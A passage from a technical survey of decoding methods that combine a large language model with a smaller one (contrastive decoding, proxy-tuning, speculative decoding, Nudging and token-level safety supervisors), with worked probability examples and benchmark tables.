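This equals the generator's logit plus w (which they write as β) times the difference between the two models' logits, so it is the usual steering equation with the generator as one of the two models in the pair. As w grows without limit, the result approaches Li and colleagues' score.

A moderate strength makes both faults milder. At w = 0.5, the stray token's ratio of 100 multiplies its probability by only 10, to about 1%. At w = 2, the multiplier is 10,000 and the token's probability rises to about 90%. "Bees" also remains more likely than "Invertebrates" at w = 0.5, with 0.40 against 0.32 before rescaling. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that the exact value of α matters little as long as the strength is below 1.

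The generator was the untuned 65-billion-parameter model from Meta's first LLaMA family, and the amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. With w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the scores were as follows.

| Task | Generator alone | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
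| StrategyQA (multi-step common sense) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Bare multiplication and subtraction | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2 | 69.9 |

The gains were large for 2023. At w = 1, the HellaSwag score rose to 88.0, higher than that of every published model except GPT-4. But subtraction helped only on tasks where the generator could reason in steps or rank given answers. When O'Brien and Lewis removed the worked reasoning from the GSM8K prompts, subtraction no longer improved results consistently. They suggest that it amplifies skills the generator has learned better than the amateur, so there is little to amplify on problems neither model can solve, such as those in MATH. Subtraction hurt commonsense reasoning more when the generator was smaller. The 30-billion-parameter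 model lost 3.6 points on CommonsenseQA.

O'Brien and Lewis also sorted the errors in 100 GSM8K answers by hand. With contrastive decoding, arithmetic slips rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. These differences are too small to support firm conclusions, but they are consistent with the poor results on bare arithmetic. In a much larger sample, contrastive decoding also reduced copying from the question, a fault closer to the one Li and colleagues set out to remove.

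The gain depends on both the subtraction strength, w, and the choice of amateur. At w = 1, the GSM8K score fell to 44.6, well below the generator's own. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the generator's score to 49.9, whereas the same model taken a tenth of the way through its training raised it to 57.0. The result therefore depends on how weak the amateur is, not on its size as such. An amateur can also be too weak. When Li and colleagues used counts of three-word sequences as the amateur, MAUVE was only 0.73, because such a crude model's mistakes have little in common with the generator's.

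### Subtraction as extrapolation

Chang and colleagues give a different account of why subtraction works. Suppose that a token's logit changes in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. The amateur and the generator are two points on that line, and adding w times their difference to the generator's logit moves further along it. The result is the logit of a hypothetical larger model, with

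size = generator's size × (generator's size / amateur's size)^w

For O'Brien and Lewis's models at w = 0.5, this is 65 billion × √(65 / 1.5), or about 430 billion parameters.

Subtracting the small model's preferences extrapolates the effect of model size, which explains why a larger gap between the models tends to help and why both should come from one family. If the small model's training data mentioned one politician more often than the large model's did, the subtraction would treat that difference as an effect of size and push the text towards a rival's name. Extrapolation also explains "obvious blindness", where the method misses an obvious answer. "Invertebrates" is much more likely under the large model than the small one, so the subtraction can rank it above the obvious answer, "Bees", even though a real, larger model would not.

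The straight line is an assumption, and the results on factual recall count against it. A real model with 430 billion parameters should recall more facts than one with 65 billion, but the extrapolated model recalled fewer. Chang and colleagues replaced the line with a curve that levels off, which they fitted to the probabilities from several model sizes. They then trained the amateur so that subtracting it would give the curve's end point. On two tests where the ordinary method did badly, their method made a 6.9-billion-parameter model predict the right words about as well as the 12-billion-parameter model in its family.

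### What to subtract from a newer model

Newer generators repeat themselves less, and at most tokens there is little to subtract. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the log-ratio at the chosen token for pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions. Its absolute value was below 0.25 at 64% of positions and below 1.0 at 81%. At a strength of 0.5, a log-ratio of 0.25 changes a token's probability by about 13% before rescaling. Most of the effect must come from a minority of tokens, but the software runs the amateur at every token. An 8-billion-parameter generator was about 1.3 times as fast alone as with a 1-billion-parameter amateur.

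Recent work has therefore looked for better things to subtract than a smaller model's general tendencies, such as the generator's own predictions from a damaged version of the text. Li and colleagues had already shown their amateur only the last token of the prompt. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no small model. It replaces the tokens the generator was most confident about with placeholders, runs the generator again on the result, and subtracts those predictions only at uncertain steps. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 3 to 5% for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. *Less is More* (2025) compared the two kinds of contrast on the model Ling-mini-2.0, and subtracting a smaller model gave the lower score.

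Another option is to prompt a model to produce the fault on purpose, then subtract its logits. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) does this to address reasoning models' habit of repeatedly checking an answer. At each step, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the generator's reasoning twice, once with an instruction to go straight to the answer and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The software adds the logits from the first reading to those of a 32-billion-parameter generator and subtracts the logits from the second, at a strength of 5. Such a high strength would be dangerous without a cutoff, so the small model can only reorder tokens within the generator's own top 95% of probability.

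Reasoning became 31% shorter across seven benchmarks. Luo and Chen describe accuracy as unchanged, though it fell by 0.9 points from 70.8%. It fell by 2.4 points on graduate-level science questions, where reasoning was shortened the most. Accuracy didn't change on the mathematics contest AIME 2025, whereas banning words such as "wait" outright lowered it by 14 points. The small model could not have solved many of these problems, but it only had to detect whether the next sentence was likely to begin another check. Most of the tokens saved came after the correct answer had first appeared.

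Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tuned a half-billion-parameter model on hate speech to make it toxic, then subtracted its preferences while a larger model rewrote toxic text. Ordinary contrastive decoding suppressed too many harmless tokens, so they limited the subtraction to the tokens that the toxic model favoured most strongly relative to the rewriter. With a 3-billion-parameter rewriter, GPT-2 XL further trained on the rewritten text produced at least one toxic continuation for 26% of prompts, compared with 48% when only a prompt guided the rewriter. With a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the subtraction made almost no difference. The same kind of contrast can also supply a training signal, as in *LightReasoner* (2025).

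### Proxy-tuning as a contrast of scale

The second grouping of the proxy-tuning formula, which starts from the small tuned model, contains a contrastive decoding score:

large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned) = small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned)

The bracket on the right is Li and colleagues' score, with the small untuned model as the amateur. In the three-token example, this score alone favours A, which the small model was tuned to avoid. The preference for B therefore comes entirely from the small tuned model.

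The two groupings give the same result only at a strength of 1. Doubling the bracket on the left doubles the effect of tuning and raises B to 0.82, while doubling the one on the right doubles the effect of size and lowers B to 0.50.

The regrouping shows that the steered model's abilities must come from the small tuned model or from the difference that size made before any tuning. Where the two untuned models agree, the output is the small tuned model's. An ability that emerges only from tuning the large model itself is in neither term, which may be why proxy-tuning recovered so little of direct tuning's gain in arithmetic. Proxy-tuning assumes that the small model's shift suits the large one, which is equivalent to assuming that size has the same effect before and after tuning.

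*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) offers some independent support for treating the effect of tuning as separable. It contrasts the tuned and untuned versions of one model to separate instruction-following from pretrained knowledge. The text generated this way can then train models of other sizes and designs.

The regrouping also resolves an apparent conflict over facts. The large-minus-small contrast improved factual accuracy in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments but reduced factual recall in O'Brien and Lewis's. Mitchell and colleagues added the contrast to a small model, which moves it towards an existing large model that has learned the facts, whereas O'Brien and Lewis added it to the large model, which moves it beyond any model that has been trained.

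## In speculative decoding, which model decides the text?

Speculative decoding uses a second model to speed up generation, whereas proxy-tuning and contrastive decoding slow it down because they have to run a second model at every token. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, developed the technique independently. It is now common in commercial systems, including the AI Overviews in Google's search engine, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. A small model, the *drafter*, proposes text and a large model checks it. Many of the words in the finished text come from the drafter, but in the standard version the drafter's token probabilities have no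 effect on how likely any text is.

### Drafting and checking

To produce one token, the hardware has to read all of a large model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic itself. Scoring several tokens that already exist takes about as long as producing one, because a single reading of the weights serves for all of them. A round of speculative decoding takes advantage of this:

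1. The drafter writes K tokens, one after another, and the software records its probabilities at each step.
2. The large model processes all K tokens in one pass, which gives its own probabilities at each of those positions and at the next one.
3. Starting with the first drafted token, the software keeps each one with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the drafter's.
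4. At the first rejection, the software throws away the rest of the draft, which followed on from the rejected token, and draws a replacement. To do so, it subtracts the drafter's probabilities from the large model's, sets any negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
5. If all K tokens survive, the software draws one more from the large model's probabilities, which it already has.

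Each pass of the large model therefore adds between 1 and K + 1 tokens. Chen and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and a 4-billion-parameter drafter that proposed four tokens at a time. The drafter made generation 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast. With random sampling, Chinchilla solved 47.0% of programming problems with the drafter and 45.1% without it, and its summaries scored 0.114 for word overlap with the drafter and 0.112 without it. Leviathan and colleagues used a 77-million-parameter drafter to make an 11-billion-parameter model up to 3.4 times as fast at translation.

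### Why the drafter's preferences vanish

The small differences in those scores are consistent with chance, because the rule reproduces the large model's distribution exactly. To see why, take a single position and any token x. The software can output x in two ways. In one, the drafter proposes x and the software keeps it, which has probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x) / q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

In the other, the software rejects the drafter's proposal and draws x as the replacement. The overall probability of a rejection, R, is one minus the sum of min(p, q) over the vocabulary. Since p sums to one, R is also the sum of max(0, p − q). This is the number by which the software divides when it rescales the replacement distribution, so the probability of reaching x this way is

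R × max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / R = max(0, p(x) − q(x))

The total is min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If q(x) is smaller, this is q(x) + p(x) − q(x). Otherwise, it is p(x) + 0. Both equal p(x), so each token has the probability the large model would have given it after the same earlier tokens. The whole text therefore also has the same probability as it would under the large model.

If the small tuned model drafts for the generator in the three-token example, it proposes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The software keeps these drafts with probabilities of 1, 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, and 1. Accepted drafts therefore contribute 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C, which means the software keeps 60% of drafts. It replaces every rejected draft with A, because A is the only token to which the generator gives a higher probability than the drafter does. This adds 0.40 to A's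 probability. The output probabilities are then 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the same as if the generator had worked alone, so the higher probability that tuning gave B in the drafter has no effect on them.

Now suppose the generator drafts and the small tuned model checks. The software keeps A a third of the time, keeps B and C every time, and replaces each rejected A with B. The output probabilities are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, which is exactly the small model's distribution, not a blend of the two. Under the exact rule, the checking model decides the text and the drafting model affects only the speed.

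Real hardware rounds its numbers, so researchers have also checked the result in practice. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, compared about 9,200 tokens of speculative output with as many from the large model alone, and a statistical test found no difference in how often each token appeared. (The gain in speed was less dependable. On Chordiya's laptop, the best of five set-ups was 1.61 times as fast as ordinary generation and three were slower.)

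Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, trained a drafter to prefer harmful responses by reversing the labels in a human preference dataset. At temperature zero, speculative decoding keeps a drafted token only if it is also the large model's top choice. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with an ordinary drafter. In a separate comparison, about 9% of outputs differed from those of the large models running alone, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding. Only 10 of 2,859 outputs changed category under an automatic safety classifier.

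### What the acceptance rate measures

The *acceptance rate* is the probability that the software keeps a drafted token. It equals the sum of min(p, q) over the vocabulary, which Leviathan and colleagues showed to be

acceptance rate = 1 − ½ × sum over tokens of |p − q|

The subtracted term is the *total variation distance*, another measure of how much two distributions differ. In the example, the models differ by 0.40 on both A and B and not at all on C, so the distance is 0.40 and the acceptance rate is 0.60. Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance is the same in both directions, so the rate did not change when the models swapped roles. Sharma (2026) points out in *When Is a Draft Accepted?* that the formula applies to sampling. At temperature zero, these two models would never agree, since one gives B the highest probability and the other gives it to A.

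The rate determines how much work the drafter saves. If the rate were a at every position, a round would produce (1 − a^(K+1)) / (1 − a) tokens on average. With a = 0.6 and K = 4, that is 2.3 tokens for each pass of the large model. Leviathan and colleagues found rates between about 0.5 and 0.9 for drafters roughly a hundredth of the large model's size. Even a table that predicted each token from only the previous one had a rate of about 0.2 on translation.

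The formula compares two models' probabilities without checking whether a token is correct, so a low acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that the drafter makes many mistakes. *Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a much better drafter than usual, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. When GPT-4o answered questions about mathematics, programming and general topics, an average of about two tokens matched the top choices of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before the first mismatch. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model also rejected a large share of the tokens in well-reviewed Wikipedia summaries. When it drafted for the 8-billion-parameter model in its family, slightly fewer tokens were accepted than when the smaller model drafted for it, even though the larger model's drafts were better.

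Most sentences have many acceptable continuations, but a synonym or a different order of steps counts as a disagreement just as a wrong number does. The models can also agree on an error. If both give the same wrong city a probability of 0.9, the software always keeps it.

Bachmann and colleagues found that the large model's response after reading a token is a better sign of whether the token is wrong. When they made the 405B model continue from the statement that the capital of France is Berlin, it corrected the statement to Paris. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a drafted token was a mistake from the large model's internal representation of it, using 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. With this classifier judging an 8B model's drafts, generation was nine times as fast as with the 405B model alone, and benchmark scores stayed about the same. However,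 the method loses the guarantee that the text follows the large model's distribution.

Disagreement can still be informative when one knows what the models are likely to disagree about. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) pairs a 1.1-billion-parameter drafter, trained to break off a harmful response even after it has begun, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that is easier to trick into harmful responses. The software checks the drafts against a combination of both models' probabilities and tracks the share it keeps in each group of seven tokens. This share was clearly lower for harmful requests than for arithmetic problems, especially near the start. When it drops, the software allows the small model's top tokens even if the large model assigns them low probability. Arithmetic is an easy comparison, however, because two models could also disagree often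 on a harmless poem and trigger the same switch.

### Letting the drafter steer

The proof does not require p to come from a single model. To sample from a blend of models, one can compute the blended distribution and check the drafts against it. Mitchell and colleagues did this by checking the small tuned model's drafts against the proxy-tuned distribution.

In *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to contrastive decoding. The amateur has to run at every token anyway, so they also used it as the drafter, and the large model runs once per round rather than once per token. With Llama 2 7B drafting four tokens at a time for the 70B model, accuracy on school word problems was 64.9%, the same as with ordinary contrastive decoding. The 70B model alone scored 64.2%, so contrastive decoding added little accuracy on this test. They calculated the 3.3-fold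 speedup from the acceptance rate rather than timing it, and assumed that the amateur takes a twentieth of the large model's time.

Other methods loosen the acceptance rule to keep more drafts, and this gives the drafter some influence over the text. Wang, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSED*, check drafts against a weighted average, λp + (1 − λ)q, and the output follows that average exactly. Leviathan and colleagues proposed *lenience*, which multiplies q by a factor ℓ below 1 before the comparison, so the software keeps a token with probability min(1, p / ℓq). No token's probability can then exceed 1/ℓ times what the large model gives it. (Consensus sampling, a later method, applies a related test to whole responses.)

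A cruder rule keeps any drafted token that passes a plausibility cutoff based on the large model's probabilities. According to *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026), the output then follows the drafter's own distribution, rescaled over the tokens that pass. With the small tuned model as drafter, the rules give these results in the three-token example:

| Rule | A | B | C | Drafts kept | Distance from the generator |
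|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60% | 0 |
| Average, λ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.20 |
| Lenience, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.30 |
| Cutoff, α = 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 | 90% | 0.48 |

For the exact rule, the average and lenience, the share of rejected drafts and the distance from the generator add up to the distance between the two models, 0.40. Wang and colleagues draw on a theorem that no rule can get below this sum, so keeping more drafts always means departing further from the generator. The cutoff does worse than it needs to. It keeps no more drafts than lenience, but the generator can only reject the drafter's choices.

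Accuracy drops mainly on hard problems. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification*, a cutoff rule was 0.4 points less accurate than the large model sampling under the same cutoff on school word problems, and 6.7 points less accurate on competition mathematics. Lenience preserved accuracy better when it limited the tokens whose probability the drafter overestimated. With that limit, a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model drafting programs for one with 72 billion kept the pass rate at 75 to 76%, about the same as under the exact rule. Without the limit, the pass rate fell to between 50 and 66%.

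Whether the answer is still correct depends largely on which disagreements the software accepts. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a word problem about birds eating beetles, accepting the drafter's different phrasing still led to the right total. In another, it led to a price of $49 for shoes that had cost $41. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose λ at each token. Accuracy benchmarks can also miss part of the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that relaxed rules weakened large models' safety behaviour more than their task performance.

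### Reward-shifted speculative sampling

All these relaxed rules pull the text towards the drafter as a whole, including the gaps in its knowledge. Proxy-tuning avoids this by dividing the tuned small model's probabilities by those of its untuned version. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds the same division into the acceptance rule, using a drafter trained on human preferences and a large model without that training.

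The exact rule would discard the effect of that training and waste most of the drafts as well. Training a 125-million-parameter drafter on preferences cut its acceptance rate with a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 0.33 to 0.08. For a 350-million-parameter drafter and a 13-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 0.42 to 0.13. Li and colleagues therefore take drafts from the small tuned model but test them as if they had come from the same model before its preference training, which serves as the untuned half of the reference pair:

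probability of keeping a token = min(1, generator's probability / small untuned model's probability)

After a rejection, they draw the replacement in proportion to

small tuned model's probability × max(0, generator's probability / small untuned model's probability − 1)

The drafts already carry the effect of tuning, so the test only has to correct for the difference between the generator and the untuned small model. Multiplying the small tuned model's probabilities by the ratio in the acceptance rule gives the proxy-tuning formula again, with acceptance and rejection in place of added logits. (Nudging, which also inserts a small tuned model's tokens into a large model's text, relies on the large model's uncertainty instead.)

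In the three-token example, the software now keeps A, B and C with probabilities of 1, 0.75 and 1. It keeps 82.5% of drafted tokens and replaces each rejected one with A. The output probabilities are 0.375 for A, 0.525 for B and 0.10 for C, so B remains the most likely token, as it was under the drafter.

The result still differs from the ideal tuned distribution, which in this example is proxy-tuning's 0.28, 0.61 and 0.12. Li and colleagues offer a proof that their method produces the ideal distribution, but the proof leaves out the constants that make each distribution sum to one. The method is exact only when the drafter's probabilities, multiplied by the ratios, add up to 1. Here the products are 0.24, 0.525 and 0.10, which add up to 0.865, so the software should keep B with a probability of 0.87 rather than 0.75. It could correct this by computing the sum at each token, but it would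 then be checking drafts against the proxy-tuned distribution, as Mitchell and colleagues did.

The method also assumes that the drafter is well aligned, meaning that training moved it towards what people prefer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify. When they scored responses with a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict human preferences, two of their three drafters scored lower after preference training than before (3.18 against 3.55, and 3.45 against 3.59). For one pair of models, they also got better results by using less than half the normal exponent on the tuned drafter's probabilities when drawing replacements.

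The table gives the average score from the same preference model, with seconds per response in brackets. "Best of several" means generating five responses (ten for Llama) and keeping the one that a small reward model scores highest.

| Large model | Alone | Exact speculative sampling | Best of several | Reward-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 3.21 (5.5) | 2.00 (3.1) | 3.28 (22.7) | 3.88 (7.8) |
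| OPT 13B | 3.13 (9.5) | 3.85 (14.9) | 3.49 (69.4) | 4.06 (13.6) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.63 (6.5) | 5.74 (7.6) | 6.37 (58.0) | 6.14 (10.7) |

Reward-shifted sampling scored 0.5 to 0.9 higher than the large model alone in all three cases, but there is reason to be cautious about these improvements. Exact speculative sampling has the same output distribution as the large model, so their scores should match, yet its scores were 1.2 lower with OPT 6.7B and 0.7 higher with OPT 13B. These gaps are as large as the improvements, and could come from chance or a fault in the implementation. All the figures come from a single run.

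Li and colleagues also report that the method beat two publicly available preference-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, which scored 5.62 and 4.85. These are weak comparisons, because neither version scored higher than the model it was meant to improve on (5.63).

The method was 2.9 to 5.4 times as fast as choosing the best of several responses. It took about 40 to 65% longer than running the large model alone.

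## Should the reference model act on every token or only some?

Proxy-tuning and contrastive decoding run the reference model at every token, although it has little to change at most of them. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a way to count the tokens that tuning affects. A tuned model writes a response, and its top choice at each position is compared with the untuned model's ranking of tokens. The position is "unshifted" if the untuned model ranks that token first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied this method to models tuned on reasoning. After training on worked examples, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%.

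At unshifted positions, proxy-tuning offers little benefit but can still add noise from the small models' probabilities. Selective guidance instead uses a *gate*, a rule that determines the positions where the reference model affects generation.

A gate can use the generator's own uncertainty to decide where the reference model should act. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared tuned and untuned versions of three large models on 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. On arithmetic problems, when untuned Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1, the tuned version preferred a different token more than 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would catch over 80% of the positions where the two versions preferred different tokens, while flagging only 11% of all positions.

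The other clue is how far the response has progressed. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, took the first 100 tokens of good responses to more than 700 prompts and had untuned models generate nine alternative openings for each. When the openings were ranked by the untuned models' probabilities, the good ones came only around the middle. The models predicted the next 50 tokens better when given more of a good response, and most of that improvement came near the start.

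This pattern may not hold for reasoning models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a small instruction-tuned one and found that their token choices tended to diverge at the beginnings of sentences throughout the response. A reference model that steered only the opening of the response would miss most of those places.

### A word when the generator is unsure

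Fei and colleagues' method, Nudging, relies on the generator's uncertainty:

1. The untuned generator writes, always taking its most probable token.
2. When its top probability falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4, a small tuned model continues the text for up to 16 tokens.
3. If this continuation reaches the end of the response, the software keeps all of it and stops. Otherwise, it keeps only the first word and the generator resumes.

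The small model inserts whole words because Llama 2 tended to complete the token "Sure" as "Surely", which usually led to worse answers. Inserting whole words also allows models with different vocabularies to work together.

In one example, 43 students try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back, so 17 do not make it. Llama 2 70B alone immediately answered 21. With Nudging, the small model supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", and the large model then worked through the steps and reached 17.

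The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of arithmetic, common sense, general knowledge and simple puzzles. Gemma 2 is a family of open-weight models from Google, and OLMo is one from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Large and small model | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Nudging | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
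| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In all three families, the combination clearly beat the small tuned model. Proxy-tuning often failed this stricter test. The small model usually supplied only about 10% of the tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words. Generation took about 15% longer than with Llama 2 70B alone.

Two puzzle tasks make Nudging look better against the large tuned models. One asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, and the tuned Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models tended to answer that the chance was 50%. The other asks for the last letters of several words. Without these two tasks, the tuned Llama 2 70B leads Nudging by 61.6 to 60.0.

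Nudging also beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points on a smaller sample. But with Gemma 2, more than half of its lead came from the last-letter task, and proxy-tuning scored higher on all three sets of arithmetic problems. Fei and colleagues also had to approximate proxy-tuning, using only tokens that appeared in each of the three models' top 100.

Because the method inserts words, an old tuned model can guide a newer untuned one from another family. Guided by the tuned Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 27B scored 65.3 on school word problems, while the tuned Llama 2 70B scored 48.5. A larger generator helped a lot more than a larger guide, which added little.

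The results were worse with Llama 3, whose developers had also used tuning to strengthen skills such as mathematics. The tuned 8B model alone scored 73.3 on the same word problems, but the untuned 70B model scored only 68.5 with its guidance. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Nudging across nine models, found that results varied widely, and proposed blending the two models' probabilities instead.

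Nudging can also disrupt a task the generator was doing reasonably well. When asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, Llama 2 70B alone wrote "You are a young, yummy, yogic, yodeling" and continued similarly. With Nudging, it wrote a polite introduction and then "You are a helpful assistant," in which only the first word starts with Y.

A second model may not be necessary for everyday requests. A prompt containing three example conversations scored 4.39 out of 5 with Llama 2, compared with 4.24 for Nudging. But the same prompt did much worse on the 11 benchmarks, and it made OLMo refuse harmless questions.

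### An opening, then a handover

Song and colleagues' Weak-to-Strong Decoding gives the small model one continuous turn at the start. The small model drafts up to 512 tokens, and the untuned generator scores them in a single pass, as in speculative decoding. The software then averages the generator's probabilities for the drafted tokens over a moving window of six, using the geometric mean:

average = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆)^(1/6)

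At the first point where the average reaches 0.8, the software discards the rest of the draft and the generator writes everything that follows. Because the average is a geometric mean, a single unlikely token can delay the handover until that token leaves the window. For example, five tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.30 average 0.78.

Song and colleagues made the small model, Pilot-3B, by further training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They paired it with three untuned generators, including Llama 3.1 70B. On TruthfulQA, which asks misleading questions, the share of the 70B model's answers that were both true and informative rose from 45.9% to 85.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses to general instructions with a baseline model's, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 2.5% to 23.7%. A prompt with carefully chosen examples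 reached only 76.5% and 9.8%. Scores on school word problems and programming stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the time per token hardly changed.

The main comparison leaves out Pilot-3B working alone, so it doesn't show how much the large model contributed to these gains. Stricter switching rules, which leave more of the text to Pilot-3B, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score considerably. On TruthfulQA, the draft had the same limit as the whole response, so Pilot-3B could in principle have written entire answers.

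One result allows the stricter test, and the combination fails it. Pilot-3B alone solved 77.3% of school word problems and the untuned Gemma 2 2B solved 33.6%, but together they solved 39.1%. On such problems the draft soon becomes predictable to the generator, so the handover comes early and Gemma, the weaker model at math, writes most of the solution.

Song and colleagues also looked at where the handover took place in 100 responses by Llama 3 70B. In 57 it came partway through a detailed answer, such as a structured list, and in 33 while the draft was still analysing the question. They conclude that the generator picks up a helpful style from the draft. High probability here means the text has become predictable, and the draft may still contain a mistake.

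### A veto when the supervisor is sure

*Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference model that generates no text. The model, MARA, is a three-layer network with about 4 million parameters, not a language model. It takes the generator's internal representation of the text with a candidate token added, and outputs probabilities for accepting and rejecting that token. The software tests the generator's likely tokens this way, from most to least probable, until MARA accepts one. If MARA rejects them all, the software uses the least probable token on the list.

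Zhang and colleagues trained the supervisor by reinforcement learning, using one 7-billion-parameter model to score responses for helpfulness and another to score them for harm. They tested it on seven instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the percentage of prompts on which the supervisor improved the response minus the percentage on which it worsened it. This difference averaged between 26 and 34 percentage points on each of three safety benchmarks.

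Some of these improvements came with large losses in helpfulness. With Mistral 7B v0.3 on HarmfulQA, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful content, harmlessness improved by 65 points and helpfulness fell by 43. The supervisor also intervened often. With Llama 3.2 1B, it rejected the generator's first choice 26 to 34% of the time. By comparison, *The Imitation Game* found that training on examples changed the first choice at 21% of positions and reinforcement learning changed it at 5%.

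Zhu and colleagues measured the supervisor's uncertainty as *entropy*, which for two options ranges from zero, when one is certain, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when both are equally likely. Entropy stayed near 0.69 on both safety and general prompts, and from the beginning of responses to the end. MARA follows every decision, however small the difference between the two probabilities.

Their method, TUSA, keeps the trained supervisor and adds a gate:

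1. The generator proposes its most probable token.
2. The software subtracts the supervisor's entropy from ln 2 to get a confidence score. A 50–50 verdict scores 0, a 60–40 verdict 0.02 and a 90–10 verdict 0.37.
3. It multiplies this by a rarity score between 0 and 1, which depends on how few documents in a large collection contain the token. Words such as "the" score close to 0.
4. If the product is below a set multiple of its average over the previous ten tokens, the generator's token stays. Otherwise, the supervisor's verdict counts. A rejection brings up the next candidate, which goes through the same check.

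Because the threshold follows the recent average, a token can pass the gate even when the supervisor's confidence is low in absolute terms. Suppose the product of rarity and confidence has averaged 0.01 and the multiple is 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.005. A token with a rarity of 0.5 then needs a confidence score of only 0.01, and a 57–43 split is enough to reach it. The multiple was below 1 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, so even tokens with below-average scores often passed.

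Across those combinations, the supervisor influenced 27 to 67% of tokens, and the software skipped it at roughly half of all steps. Skipping it saved almost no time compared with MARA, because running the generator took 94% of the total time.

The next table compares TUSA with MARA on three safety benchmarks. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which TUSA's response was better minus the percentage on which it was worse.

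| Generator | SafeRLHF, helpful | SafeRLHF, harmless | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, helpful | HarmfulQA, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 36.2 | −5.5 | 28.3 | −11.6 | 17.2 | −7.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 28.9 | −19.6 | 11.9 | −6.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 6.0 | −1.5 | 7.1 | −10.1 | 9.0 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 3.5 | −2.0 | 12.6 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
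| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Harmlessness fell in nine of the 15 comparisons, including eight of the nine with Mistral models, while helpfulness fell in only one. With Mistral, the gate therefore made responses more helpful but lost some of the supervisor's caution. Compared with the generators without any supervisor, TUSA was less harmless in only three of 15 comparisons, by at most 1.6 points, and less helpful in three, by at most 4.1.

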